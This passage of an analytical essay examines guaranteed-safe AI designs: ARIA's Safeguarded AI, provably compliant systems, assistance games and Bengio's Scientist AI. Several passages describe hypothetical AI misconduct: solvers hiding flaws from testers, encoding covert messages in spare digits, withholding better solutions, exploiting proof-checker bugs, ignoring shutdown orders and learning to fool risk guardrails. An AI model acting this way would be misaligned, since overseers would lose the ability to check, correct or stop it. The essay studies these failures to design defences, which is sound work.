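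Neither experiment targeted knowledge of people, which would be much harder to isolate. Biological threats take up a small part of the internet, but almost every novel, news report and email contains something about what people want or believe. A list of words that signal such content would flag most of the training set. It would be more practical to choose what to keep, as with the mathematics-only prover, and then use token filtering to remove acknowledgements and asides from that text.

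Filtering also slows learning without stopping it. A small model learns almost no medicine with 1/7,000 of the computing power. A frontier model uses so much more computing power that the same fraction might still be enough for it to gain a useful understanding of people. But filtering became more effective as Rathi and Radford's models grew, so the fraction might be far smaller for a frontier model. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, so their experiments can't show how much a filtered frontier model would learn.

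Developers would need a test to know whether the filtering had worked, but there is no equivalent of medical licensing exams for knowledge of people. They could show the solver 1,000 pairs of explanations and ask which one in each pair an official accepted. A solver that knew nothing about people would usually score between 47% and 53%, so a score of 60% would reveal a human model. A score near 50% would be weaker evidence that it had none, because the solver might know more than it shows or fail to understand the question.

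### What a formal task reveals

Filtering a subject out of a model's training data does not prevent the model from using information about that subject in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biological threats, each based on the summary of a research paper. The filtered models did well when the summary was included with the question.

The solver can also learn about people from formal tasks. Suppose the grid's world model includes half-hourly demand for each home. A home whose demand drops almost to zero for two weeks in August probably belongs to someone on holiday. If the specification allows most homes to lose power for a day but one home for only four hours, someone in that home may depend on a medical device.

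How much the solver can infer depends on what it was trained on. Where a prover trained only on mathematics would find a low stretch in a sequence and a constraint with a smaller number than the others, a frontier model could recognise the holiday and the medical device. Renaming the variables would not help much, because a frequency target of 50 and a pattern that repeats every 48 half-hours are enough to suggest a power grid. The model might then guess the country and which officials would review its work.

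Engineers could reveal less by combining homes into districts, or by replacing the demand records with limits. For example, the world model might contain only the assumption that national demand stays between 15 and 60 gigawatts and changes by at most 1 gigawatt a minute. These limits reveal very little about people, but the controller would have to hold enough reserve for every demand pattern within them, which would make it safe but expensive to run.

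The solver's output can also reveal facts about people. A certificate that every home's limit holds might list the homes. Ammann wants certificates that outsiders can check without seeing sensitive information, and points to research on zero-knowledge proofs, which let a checker verify that a statement is true without learning anything else.

### How a checker limits an untrusted solver

If developers can't keep the solver ignorant of people, they can still use a verifier to limit what it can do with that knowledge. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Levels 1 to 5 are tests, ranging from improvised ones to automated attacks that also monitor the system's internal states. Levels 6 and 7 would cover every case only if they ran forever. Strong guarantees require level 8, 9 or 10.

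| Level | What the verifier establishes | Grid example |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | How much remains unchecked after a limited time | No blackout in 99% of possible situations, with 1% still to check |
| 9 | A limit that the true probability of failure can't exceed | A blackout risk of at most 1 in 30 a year |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check | The same limit, with a proof of a few pages |

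At the lower levels, a solver that understood its testers could hide a flaw by producing a controller that behaves well in the situations they are likely to try. At level 8, it would have to hide the flaw in the unchecked 1%. At level 9, it can't hide any flaw that would push the risk, as measured on the world model, above the limit. For formal proofs, Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient, because people need to understand only the checker.

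The checker treats a proof certificate the same way whatever produced it, so the solver may use anything it knows in its search, including guesses about people. The solver can influence the result only by choosing among the outputs that pass.

The checker has to be correct, and real ones have had faults. The proof language Lean relies on a small trusted program called a kernel. In July 2026, its developers fixed a flaw that could have let a false theorem through (Lean release notes, 2026). *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, which raised the worry that an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an AI do this without being asked to.

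One response was to build more checkers, since a false proof is unlikely to fool several of them at once. There are now 36. Breitner also created a formally verified checker, which comes with a proof that it accepts only valid proofs. Mathematicians used it in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### How well this works in mathematics

Mathematics is the best test so far of pairing a strong solver with a trusted checker. In an early success, Google DeepMind (2024) built AlphaProof, a specialised system that combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero, a method for learning by trial and error. It was trained on about 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia's (2025) summary of the team's paper in *Nature*. AlphaProof and a geometry system together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 28 points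 out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

General models have since gone much further. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, which it attributed to an "internal frontier model" (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). About 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of a mathematician who works with Lean. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully or partly solved 372 of about 4,000 open problems, and that 63% of those solutions were complete.

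Writing formal proofs has also become much faster. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, considers OpenAI's 166-page solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Using an old rule of thumb of 40 hours per textbook page, and assuming that a research page takes 20 times as long, he estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalise it, compared with the 17 hours OpenAI needed.

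These results weaken the practical case for a mathematics-only prover, because general models can already do its work. They don't show that a specialised prover would have failed, since AlphaProof's Olympiad result is two years older.

OpenAI withdrew three of the October papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence that formal proofs prevent such errors. About 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so three chosen at random would all lack it about one time in six (0.55³ ≈ 0.17).

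Lean code also helps only if it states the right theorem. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and the author forgot to exclude it. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily assume the main theorem had been checked.

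Some statements are too long to check by eye. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem about symmetry. Understanding the statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena reports that its author has met no one who claims to have checked all the important ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, because a mistake would probably have made the theorem false.

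Safety specifications lack this protection. The rule that allowed repeated 59-minute power cuts was easier to satisfy than the rule the officials wanted, so a proof was easier to find. A mathematician can treat a successful proof as some evidence that the statement is right, but for a grid engineer, an unexpectedly easy proof may be a sign that the specification has a loophole.

### What passes the checker anyway

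A valid proof will pass the checker even if the specification or world model it is based on is wrong. A solver that knows about people could make these errors more dangerous by looking for loopholes whose effects reviewers would be slow to notice. A solver without that knowledge would still find loopholes, but it would not choose them based on who might notice.

The output can also carry information that has nothing to do with the proof. Suppose a controller contains 1,000 numbers, and the last two digits of each can take any value without affecting the certificate. The solver could encode about 6,600 bits in these digits, enough for 830 characters of text. The digits would look meaningless to people, but another AI that later studied the controller might be able to read the message. To remove any such message, engineers could round the numbers with a simple program and run the checker again.

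Output can be harmful before anyone checks it. Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had generated. He first put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of a computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files.

Even a correct specification leaves many choices open. Suppose the grid must occasionally disconnect one of 20 districts, and the specification limits only how often this happens. The checker would accept a controller that rotates through the districts, but it would also accept one that always disconnects the district whose residents are least likely to complain. Only a solver with some model of people could choose the second controller for that reason. A tie-breaking rule would remove this choice, but someone would have to notice it first.

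A checker also can't ensure that a solver submits the best solution it can find. Suppose officials ask for a controller that keeps the blackout risk below 1 in 30. The solver reports that it found none, but offers one with a valid proof that the risk is below 1 in 20. The officials may then relax the limit. If the solver had withheld a better controller, it would have changed the specification without submitting a false proof.

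In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann acknowledges this kind of dependence on the AI, writing that how much AI can contribute "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". The officials could give the same task to another company's solver, or ask for a proof that no controller meets the original limit. But two solvers can share a failing, and a proof of impossibility may be much harder to find than a controller.

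## Do other guaranteed-safe proposals put human models in the same place?

Several of the people who wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with Dalrymple have their own designs, which put human models in different places. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro try to rely on as little knowledge of people as possible. Stuart Russell makes that knowledge central to the machine that acts. Yoshua Bengio puts the knowledge in a predictor that estimates whether other systems' actions would be harmful.

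### Hardware with built-in limits

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that DNA synthesisers, which make DNA to order, should have a "provable contract", meaning secure hardware that checks each job against a formal rule before the machine starts. The rule might be that the machine never makes any pathogen on a list. The specification is then the list, and the world model covers chemistry and electronics, so neither has to describe what customers want.

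Tegmark and Omohundro use the term "provably compliant system" for anything that provably meets a formal specification. Computer chips, for example, would run only proof-carrying code, which comes with a proof that it obeys the chip's rules. Tegmark and Omohundro discuss a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA and spreads the virus by drone. The group would face separate checks on the design software, the chips, the synthesiser and the drones, and none would depend on identifying the group as terrorists.

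Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that the finished software will usually not be a neural network. A network would learn a task, and AI tools would then turn what it had learned into ordinary code that a verifier can handle. The code could omit whatever the network knew about people, unless the task required it. But they concede that an AI may need roughly human-level intelligence to turn its own knowledge into code, and that some researchers think this would be too late. Their alternative is to have a different AI study the network from outside.

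People would write the specifications, with AI helping them to leave nothing out, so this design has a drafter too. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with properties that are easy to state, such as a rule that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials. People can still defeat the purpose of such a rule. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code meant to prevent unauthorised launches of US nuclear missiles was eight zeros. A lock with that code could have met its specification. An AI that tricks an employee into revealing a password and logs in with it doesn't break the login rule either.

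Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail people, so they don't want small groups to control dangerous equipment. Provable contracts would set the exact conditions for each action, and "meta-contracts" would govern changes to those conditions, for example by fixing a voting procedure. This protects the operator of a DNA synthesiser from pressure but not the voters, so an AI that can't get a banned pathogen made might still persuade them to remove it from the list.

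### Assistance games

Russell's approach, the assistance game (also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), depends on a human model from the start. In it, a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that helps a person make office supplies. The person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

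Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Working alone, they would make two staples. If the robot assumes that people always act as if they were alone, it infers only that θ is below 0.5. If it initially treated all values of θ as equally likely, its average estimate becomes 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to the person. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own two items and gains 4.1 from the robot's. People therefore have a reason to behave differently when a machine is learning from them, and the machine has to allow for this.

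### When asking is better than acting

The same uncertainty can give a machine a reason to let people stop it, as Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Suppose a home energy assistant could turn the heating down overnight. There is a 70% chance that this would suit the household and be worth £10 to them. There is a 30% chance that someone is ill, in which case it would do £20 worth of harm. The assistant can act at once or ask first:

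- Acting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = £1 on average.
- Asking is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = £7, if the household always answers correctly.

Asking is better because the household stops the plan exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, if the person decides rationally, asking is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the machine is unsure whether the action would be good or bad. Their model assumes that asking doesn't burden the person, which may not be true in the middle of the night.

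Now suppose the household gives the wrong answer with probability e. Asking is then worth

0.7 × 10(1 − e) − 0.3 × 20e = 7 − 13e

This is more than £1 as long as e is below about 46%. But the machine has to estimate e, and a wrong estimate can remove the benefit in several ways:

- The household always answers correctly, but the machine's model treats the answers as random (e = 0.5). Asking appears to be worth only 50p, so the machine acts without asking, and the household is £6 worse off on average.
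- The machine's model treats the household as reliable, but they have got used to pressing "yes" without reading. The machine asks every night, and the result is the same as if it hadn't.
- The machine is 99% sure that the household would welcome the change. It then acts without asking if its estimate of e is above about 2%.

A machine is sometimes right to ignore people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a car driving a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. The difficulty is that the machine decides which people, like the toddler, should not be able to switch it off.

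Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a machine with a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. In half of the faulty cases, it ignores every instruction, including an order to shut down, and causes a loss of 50. The largest possible gain in the other cases is 2. The average result is at best 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6, whatever the person does. If engineers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, a person can achieve an average of 0.9, but only if the machine can't avoid the situation in which people can give the order. Carey would rather rely on one small verified module than on the machine's whole account of what people value. Guaranteed-safe AI relies on a small proof checker for much the same reason.

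A machine can also fail even when its list of possible goals is right. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes from blocks. The person's shape needs the next block at the side, while the other shape allows it at the side or on top. The person puts a block at the side. If the robot assumes that people act as if they were alone, this move is only two-to-one evidence for the person's shape. A robot that started with 30% confidence in that shape ends with 46%, so it completes the wrong one.

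A robot that expects people to send signals would do better, because it can infer that someone who wanted the other shape would have put the block on top. Critics object that this inference is more sensitive to mistakes about whether people are signalling. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the inference makes the robot easier to correct even when the model of the person is inaccurate.

### Larger assistance games

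For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft without being told the design. Their assistance game had more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier ones had fewer than 20. The assistant reduced a simulated person's building actions from 200 to 158 and also saved real players a significant amount of work.

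The neural network in Laidlaw and colleagues' system predicts the person's next actions and the reward, and a search uses both predictions to choose what to do. The human model is therefore part of the solver, whereas Dalrymple's 2022 architecture would have given the solver almost no information about people. Laidlaw and colleagues consider an accurate human model essential.

They also argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the machine's reward depends on what the person really wants rather than on their feedback. This answers Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about approval only if the model of the person is right. If it is wrong, the machine has a mistaken goal and detailed knowledge of the person who should correct it.

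An electricity grid would add another difficulty, because it serves millions of people who want different things. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues note in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) that impossibility theorems about voting apply to games in which a machine assists several people, so people may have reasons to mislead the machine. For example, customers might leave their heating on to appear more in need of power.

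### A predictor without goals

Bengio's design, Scientist AI, would have extensive knowledge of people but no goals concerning them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed it as a safer alternative to AI agents. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, published a formal safety argument for it in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026).

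An ordinary language model learns to imitate what people write. If managers often write "the backup generator passed its test", the model learns to write that too. Scientist AI's training data would instead record that a particular manager wrote this on a particular date. The predictor would then estimate the probability of each possible explanation for why the manager wrote it, including that the statement is true.

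Suppose 80% of generators pass. Managers report a pass 95% of the time when the generator passed and 40% of the time when it failed. A reported pass then raises the probability that the generator passed to 0.76/(0.76 + 0.08), or about 90%. If managers report a pass 95% of the time regardless of the result, the probability stays at 80%. The predictor therefore has to model when people lie, guess or repeat what they have heard. Bengio and colleagues want it to treat threats and ambitions in human text the same way, as facts about the writers rather than drives to copy.

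Scientist AI's training would never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers. A system rewarded for forecasts that come true might learn to announce bank runs, because the announcement would help cause them. Scientist AI would learn from a fixed set of data, and developers could not choose between versions according to what happened after deployment. Separate code would handle any actions. Before each action, including the release of an answer, this code would use the predictor to estimate the probability of harm, and would block the action if that probability exceeded the risk of giving no answer by too much.

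The main theorem is

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with any given level of training error, before training favours some over others. C is the most by which training can multiply this share. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues do not measure either number, but they argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of risk, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such underestimates.

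The argument is weaker if a single cause can produce many matching underestimates. For example, if most accident reports in the training data play down the same danger, the predictor might underestimate that danger everywhere without having a hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes from the theorem, and they leave open whether the data are good enough to recognise every important hazard. They also specify what converting human text must achieve, but they don't give a finished method for doing it. LawZero adds in its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), that the case does not cover deliberate misuse or more capable agents built on top of the predictor.

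Tests of similar guardrails have had mixed results. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that checking an agent's actions against their predicted consequences could provide useful protection, but the benefit varied between models and settings. The agents sometimes completed fewer tasks, and relying more on predictions did not consistently make them safer.

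### A cautious limit on the probability of harm

A predictor may find several theories that fit the data but disagree about whether an action is dangerous. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare this to a committee in which one unknown member is right. If that member expects harm, the average of all the members' estimates could still be low. The highest estimate of harm would be safe to use, but it might come from a member whose theory is very implausible. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose dropping the implausible theories and using the highest estimate among the rest.

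The guardrail ranks the theories by their current probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose there are four theories, all equally likely before any data arrived.

| Theory | Current probability | Estimated chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 0.2% |
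| C | 15% | 4% |
| D | 5% | 30% |

The weighted average is 2.2%. With α = 0.1, the guardrail drops theory D, so the limit is 4%. With α = 0.01, it keeps all four theories, and the limit is 30%. The true risk stays within the limit at all times with probability at least 1 − α/P, where P is the true theory's starting probability. Here P is 25%, so the 4% limit holds with probability at least 60%, and the 30% limit with probability at least 96%. If the true theory was never on the list, P is zero and there is no guarantee.

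Requiring high confidence can make the guardrail too strict to be useful. Bengio and colleagues tested it in a simple game in which rewards above a certain size caused an explosion. The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was very small. It rejected few when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent.

The theories can also differ about what people meant by harm. Repeated 59-minute power cuts, for example, would be harmless if officials meant a limit of one hour per outage, but harmful if they meant one hour per day. The guardrail would block a controller that planned such cuts, but only if the daily reading was on the list of theories and remained plausible. It could therefore catch a loophole that a drafter's single formula would miss.

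Records of harm cause a similar ambiguity, because the theories "harm occurred" and "someone recorded harm" fit the data equally well until somebody tampers with the records. If the guardrail keeps both theories, it can treat the first attempt at tampering as harmful. Bengio and colleagues do not know how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimates. If an agent learned to do this, the guardrail would no longer be an independent audit.

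### What each proposal has to get right about people

In Scientist AI, the predictor serves as the world model and also does much of the verification. Unlike a small proof checker, it would depend on a very detailed human model. The table compares the three proposals with ARIA's programme.

| Proposal | Where most of the knowledge about people sits | What it has to get right about people |
|---|---|---|
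| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | The drafter and the specification, and also the solver if it is a frontier model | What people mean by the limits they approve, and how they behave around the system |
| Provably compliant systems | Short specifications and the rules for changing them | How people handle passwords and permissions, and whether an AI could persuade them to weaken the rules |
| Assistance games | The solver | How people's actions and answers reflect what they want, how often they make mistakes, and when they are trying to teach |
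| Scientist AI | The world model, which also serves as part of the verifier | When people's statements are true, what they would count as harm, and how they would react to an action |

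## What does keeping human models out of the solver cost?

A solver that knows nothing about people can't do some jobs and may do others less well. People have to write down more in advance, and the solver can't warn them when they have asked for something they won't like. These drawbacks are easy to confuse with those of requiring a formal guarantee, which apply whatever the solver knows. To separate the two, researchers would have to give the same task and proof checker to two solvers, only one of which had learned from human writing. Most of the available evidence concerns the drawbacks of the guarantee.

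### Tasks that don't fit

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis lists seven criteria for an early application, four of which are practical. The problem should come in a range of sizes, a lack of trust should be holding automation back, a solution should be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and a method should already exist to compare the solution with.

The other three criteria exclude many tasks that involve people. Scientists must already understand the problem in principle and be able to measure it. The problem must also be predictable in principle, so that tiny differences at the start don't dominate the outcome. The data must be free of systematic bias, unless the team has a plan for handling it. The table applies these three criteria to four tasks.

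| Task | Known in principle? | Predictable in principle? | Free of unmanaged bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid balancing | Yes: engineers know the physics and can measure demand | Mostly: the habits of millions of customers average out | Mostly, though a rule for choosing whom to disconnect could be unfair |
| Clinical trials | Partly: the statistical methods are standard, but the drug's effect is still unknown | Yes for large groups, much less for one patient | Only if the team allows for differences between volunteers and future patients |
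| Teaching | Partly: there is no agreed model of how a particular pupil learns | Poorly for one pupil | Doubtful: test scores also reflect pupils' home lives |
| Negotiation | No: each side hides what it would accept | No: one remark can change everything that follows | Doubtful: past deals reflect who had more power |

The thesis lists grid balancing and clinical trials as possible applications, but not teaching or negotiation. Ammann makes a similar distinction in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, where she considers the approach less suitable for problems that depend on what individuals do, unless their differences average out.

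Suppose each of a million homes has a 1% chance of boiling a kettle in a given minute, independently of the others. The number of kettles in use will almost always be between 9,700 and 10,300, so a grid operator can plan for the demand without knowing anything about a particular household. A tutor can't rely on averaging in this way because there is only one pupil to predict. Averaging also fails on the grid when people act together, as with the smart tariffs Bell warned about.

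A solver could still do the formal parts of the excluded jobs, such as timetabling lessons or finding a fair deal once both sides had written down their preferences. But it couldn't work out why a pupil keeps making the same mistake, or what the other side in a negotiation would really settle for.

Even cybersecurity, the programme's current focus, involves people. In its 2026 call for proposals, ARIA cites an estimate that 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that don't rely on phishing, other ways of tricking people, or compromised suppliers. Perfectly verified code would not stop the attacks behind the other 60–70%, which ARIA expects other defences to deal with.

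One reader of Ammann's essay asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if people used powerful AI only for tasks they could formally verify. The figures in the 2024 thesis that appear to answer this question are assumptions.

### Where the 5%, 6% and 20% came from

Dalrymple hoped that competitors in AI would agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, until it was safe to remove that restriction. He thought they might agree if the wait was shorter than 15 years and the restricted systems produced more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value in the meantime.

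A chart in the thesis shows three combinations of these numbers. The last column here follows from the thesis's discount rate of 5.33% a year, which makes later returns worth less than earlier ones.

| Point on the chart | Length of the wait | Share of value earned during the wait | Share of total value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people saw the approach in 2024 | 30 years | 3% | 23% |
| How they would see it after a successful programme | 13 years | 6% | 54% |
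| How it would really be after a successful programme | 10 years | 20% (16.9% in the appendix) | 66% |

If T is the wait in years and a is the share earned during it, the share of total value kept is

a(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ, where γ = 1/1.0533

With T = 10 and a = 16.9%, this gives the thesis's figure of about 66%. But if the restricted systems produced no value for ten years, the result would still be 59%, because the model assumes people get the full value of AI afterwards. The total therefore depends much more on the length of the wait than on how well a certified controller performs.

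In the first row, the model predicts deadlock, with neither side wanting to cooperate. In the other two rows, each side does best by cooperating as long as the other does too, which game theorists call a stag hunt. The model also uses a 50% probability that AI causes a catastrophic accident. A footnote justifies this figure as the "least confident" choice, which is a mathematical convention and not an estimate from data.

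These percentages cover every use of AI, so none of them measures the loss from keeping human models out of a solver. In any case, the solver in the 2024 plan was a frontier model that knew a great deal about people. Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026 doesn't use the percentages.

### Measured performance

The programme had planned to measure how a guarantee affects a controller's performance. Its machine-learning area was supposed to train a controller in simulation and show that it had verified safety bounds, outperformed uncertified controllers and coped better with adverse events. ARIA cancelled that area in the pivot.

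ARIA funded nine first-phase application projects. One of them, SAGEflex, aims to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's grid. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes the project's plan to produce safety specifications, a series of test problems and a software platform, but gives no results. ARIA's account of the supply-chain project reports interviews, mathematical models and a set of promising applications, but no performance figures. ARIA has said that all the first-phase projects will continue until their scheduled end.

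The Oxford team explains why comparing performance alone can mislead. Researchers have had successes with the kind of AI that SAGEflex uses, in which many devices learn to make decisions together, but grid operators haven't adopted it because it lacks safety guarantees. If an uncertified controller could save £100 million a year and a certified one £60 million, the guarantee seems to cost £40 million a year, but it is worth £60 million a year if operators refuse to use the uncertified controller.

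Averages can also hide rare, large losses. *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (2026) points out that learning methods for power distribution usually maximise the average result, which leaves them vulnerable when grid risks are lopsided. A controller that costs £100 every day has the same average cost as one that costs £50 on 99 days and £5,050 on the hundredth, but an operator would probably prefer the first.

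Certified controllers are hard to scale. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) points out that many grid decisions are choices among discrete combinations, which makes methods with theoretical guarantees hard to apply. A grid with 40 switches, each open or closed, has about a trillion possible settings.

In drug testing, guaranteeing a limit on errors can reduce the chance of detecting a real effect only slightly. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes an AI system that analyses studies of whether two versions of a drug are equivalent, and whose methods change over time. The aim is to ensure that the chance of wrongly declaring two drugs equivalent never exceeds 5%. To leave a margin, the procedure checks each new version of the system against a limit of 4.52%. In a simple one-sided test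 with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the stricter limit would reduce that chance to about 79%.

The margin helps guard against updates that can be wrong in ways that are hard to see. The procedure rejected four updates that changed nothing at the sample sizes in the original tests but would have raised the error rate at other sizes. The analyst can also defer a decision to a person, and deferrals don't count as errors. An analyst that deferred every case would meet the limit, so a fair comparison has to include the work it leaves for people.

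These systems mostly deal with machines or statistics. The strictest limits have caused more problems when people were nearby, as with the robots that freeze in crowds, though better models of people reduced the freezing.

### The work of writing models and proofs

Formal verification used to take a lot of skilled labour. According to ARIA, verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel with 9,300 lines of code, took about 27 person-years. At that rate, a million-line program would take almost 3,000 person-years, and verification has tended to scale poorly to larger systems. CompCert, a verified compiler, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

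AI has made proofs much easier to produce. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, for which off-the-shelf models had to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in a language called Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Models have improved a great deal since then. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) describes how a team used general-purpose AI to write a Lean version of zlib, a compression library found on almost every computer. The team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

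The clearest estimate of how many hours AI saves, which success rates don't measure, comes from mathematics. Cook's figures for OpenAI's fluid-flow proof imply that AI was nearly 8,000 times as fast as people. Even if that estimate is ten times too high, AI was still nearly 800 times as fast.

But in the benchmark, the specifications already existed, and the theorem about zlib fits in one sentence. Specifying a limit on harm to electricity customers requires defining harm, modelling the grid and deciding how much risk is acceptable. Ammann writes that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

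Suppose a project needs ten person-years for proofs and two for its model and specification. If AI does the proofs 100 times faster, the total falls from 12 person-years to 2.1. The model and specification account for about 95% of that, so speeding up the proofs further could save at most another 0.1 person-years.

ARIA expects each of its new cybersecurity teams to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 on computing in an average eight-week cycle. Over eight cycles, that comes to up to £1.6 million, about half of a £3 million award.

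AI can also help draft models and specifications. In her reply to critics, Ammann welcomes this but doesn't want to automate the work completely, because the AI's mistakes or hidden aims could then enter the model. People would still have to check the AI's work.

Keeping human models out of the solver adds work because every fact about people that affects the answer must first go into the specification or the world model. Checking a proof takes the same effort whether or not the solver contains human models.

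### Help from a solver that understands its users

When people ask for something, they usually rely on the listener to fill in what they leave out. Suppose a grid operator asks for a maintenance plan that cuts off each street for at most two hours a year. Work at either 3 a.m. or 6 p.m. could meet this limit. A solver with a model of people would probably choose 3 a.m., when most of them are asleep, but one without it might choose 6 p.m. because that gave the repair crew a slightly shorter route.

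Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant gives some idea of how useful this understanding can be. With a model of its user, it saved a simulated person 21% of their building actions. An assistant without such a model might have saved some of these too, so the figure doesn't show exactly how much the model contributed.

A separate AI that understands people could provide much of this help by reviewing the solver's plans, but this could delay approval. Suppose a request leaves out four things that people care about, and each weekly review uncovers one. The fifth plan would be the first to account for all four, so approval would take five weeks. If the solver had guessed three of the four correctly, approval would take two weeks.

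However, the written specification would not include the three correct guesses, so the proof wouldn't cover them. A later version of the solver might guess differently and still produce a valid certificate. The slower process produces a specification that includes all four points, which matters more for a controller that will run for years than for a plan that people will use once.

The slower process may never finish for tasks that nobody can specify well. Kumar and Garrabrant conceded that precise specifications usually leave out something important. The main alternative is to let the machine infer what people mean, and losing that option matters most for the tasks that the application criteria exclude.

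### Objections to formal models in general

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but it covered only certain faults in the code. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore have reduced the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

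Ammann agrees that a guarantee is about a model, but replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model might set only an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature, which can be correct even if nobody can predict the temperature itself. She also relies on monitors that switch to a backup when the data depart from the model. Her answer is good where a cautious range is narrow enough to be useful, but engineers can find that out only by trying.

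Dickson also accuses supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme, replied that a specification can itself contain a probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition supports him. But Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal for DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens sounds like an absolute promise.

Dickson also objects that a buyer can't tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them, which might have a hidden defect. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie each proof to a particular system. She concedes that people would also have to trust the hardware, so part of the problem remains.

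Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but not with the harder work of modelling, at least until it was superintelligent. He was right about proofs. Ammann expected AI to help with modelling much sooner, and there is less evidence on that. Language models can write formal specifications, but they often write the wrong ones.

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, objects that somebody still has to show that a world model matches reality. He would rather spend that time studying the threats directly. Ammann answers that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that in hers they are at least written down where people can inspect them. Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that software written out in explicit rules can compete with machine learning at what machine learning does best. The gatekeeper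 design partly avoids this objection, because its controller can be a neural network.

A commenter on Ammann's essay, who had attended the workshop where researchers drafted the 2024 paper, called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the paper was less than a year old and nobody had promised major projects by then. Ammann's essay points to existing uses in aviation, railways and autonomous vehicles, and to verified software such as seL4.

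Those examples show that formal methods work, but not that a gatekeeper can control a powerful AI. ARIA wrote that the programme's success would depend on showing that its gatekeeper worked in a safety-critical field. Since then, AI-written proofs about real software have weakened the complaint for code, but ARIA dropped the funding round most likely to address it for physical systems.

### Objections about people

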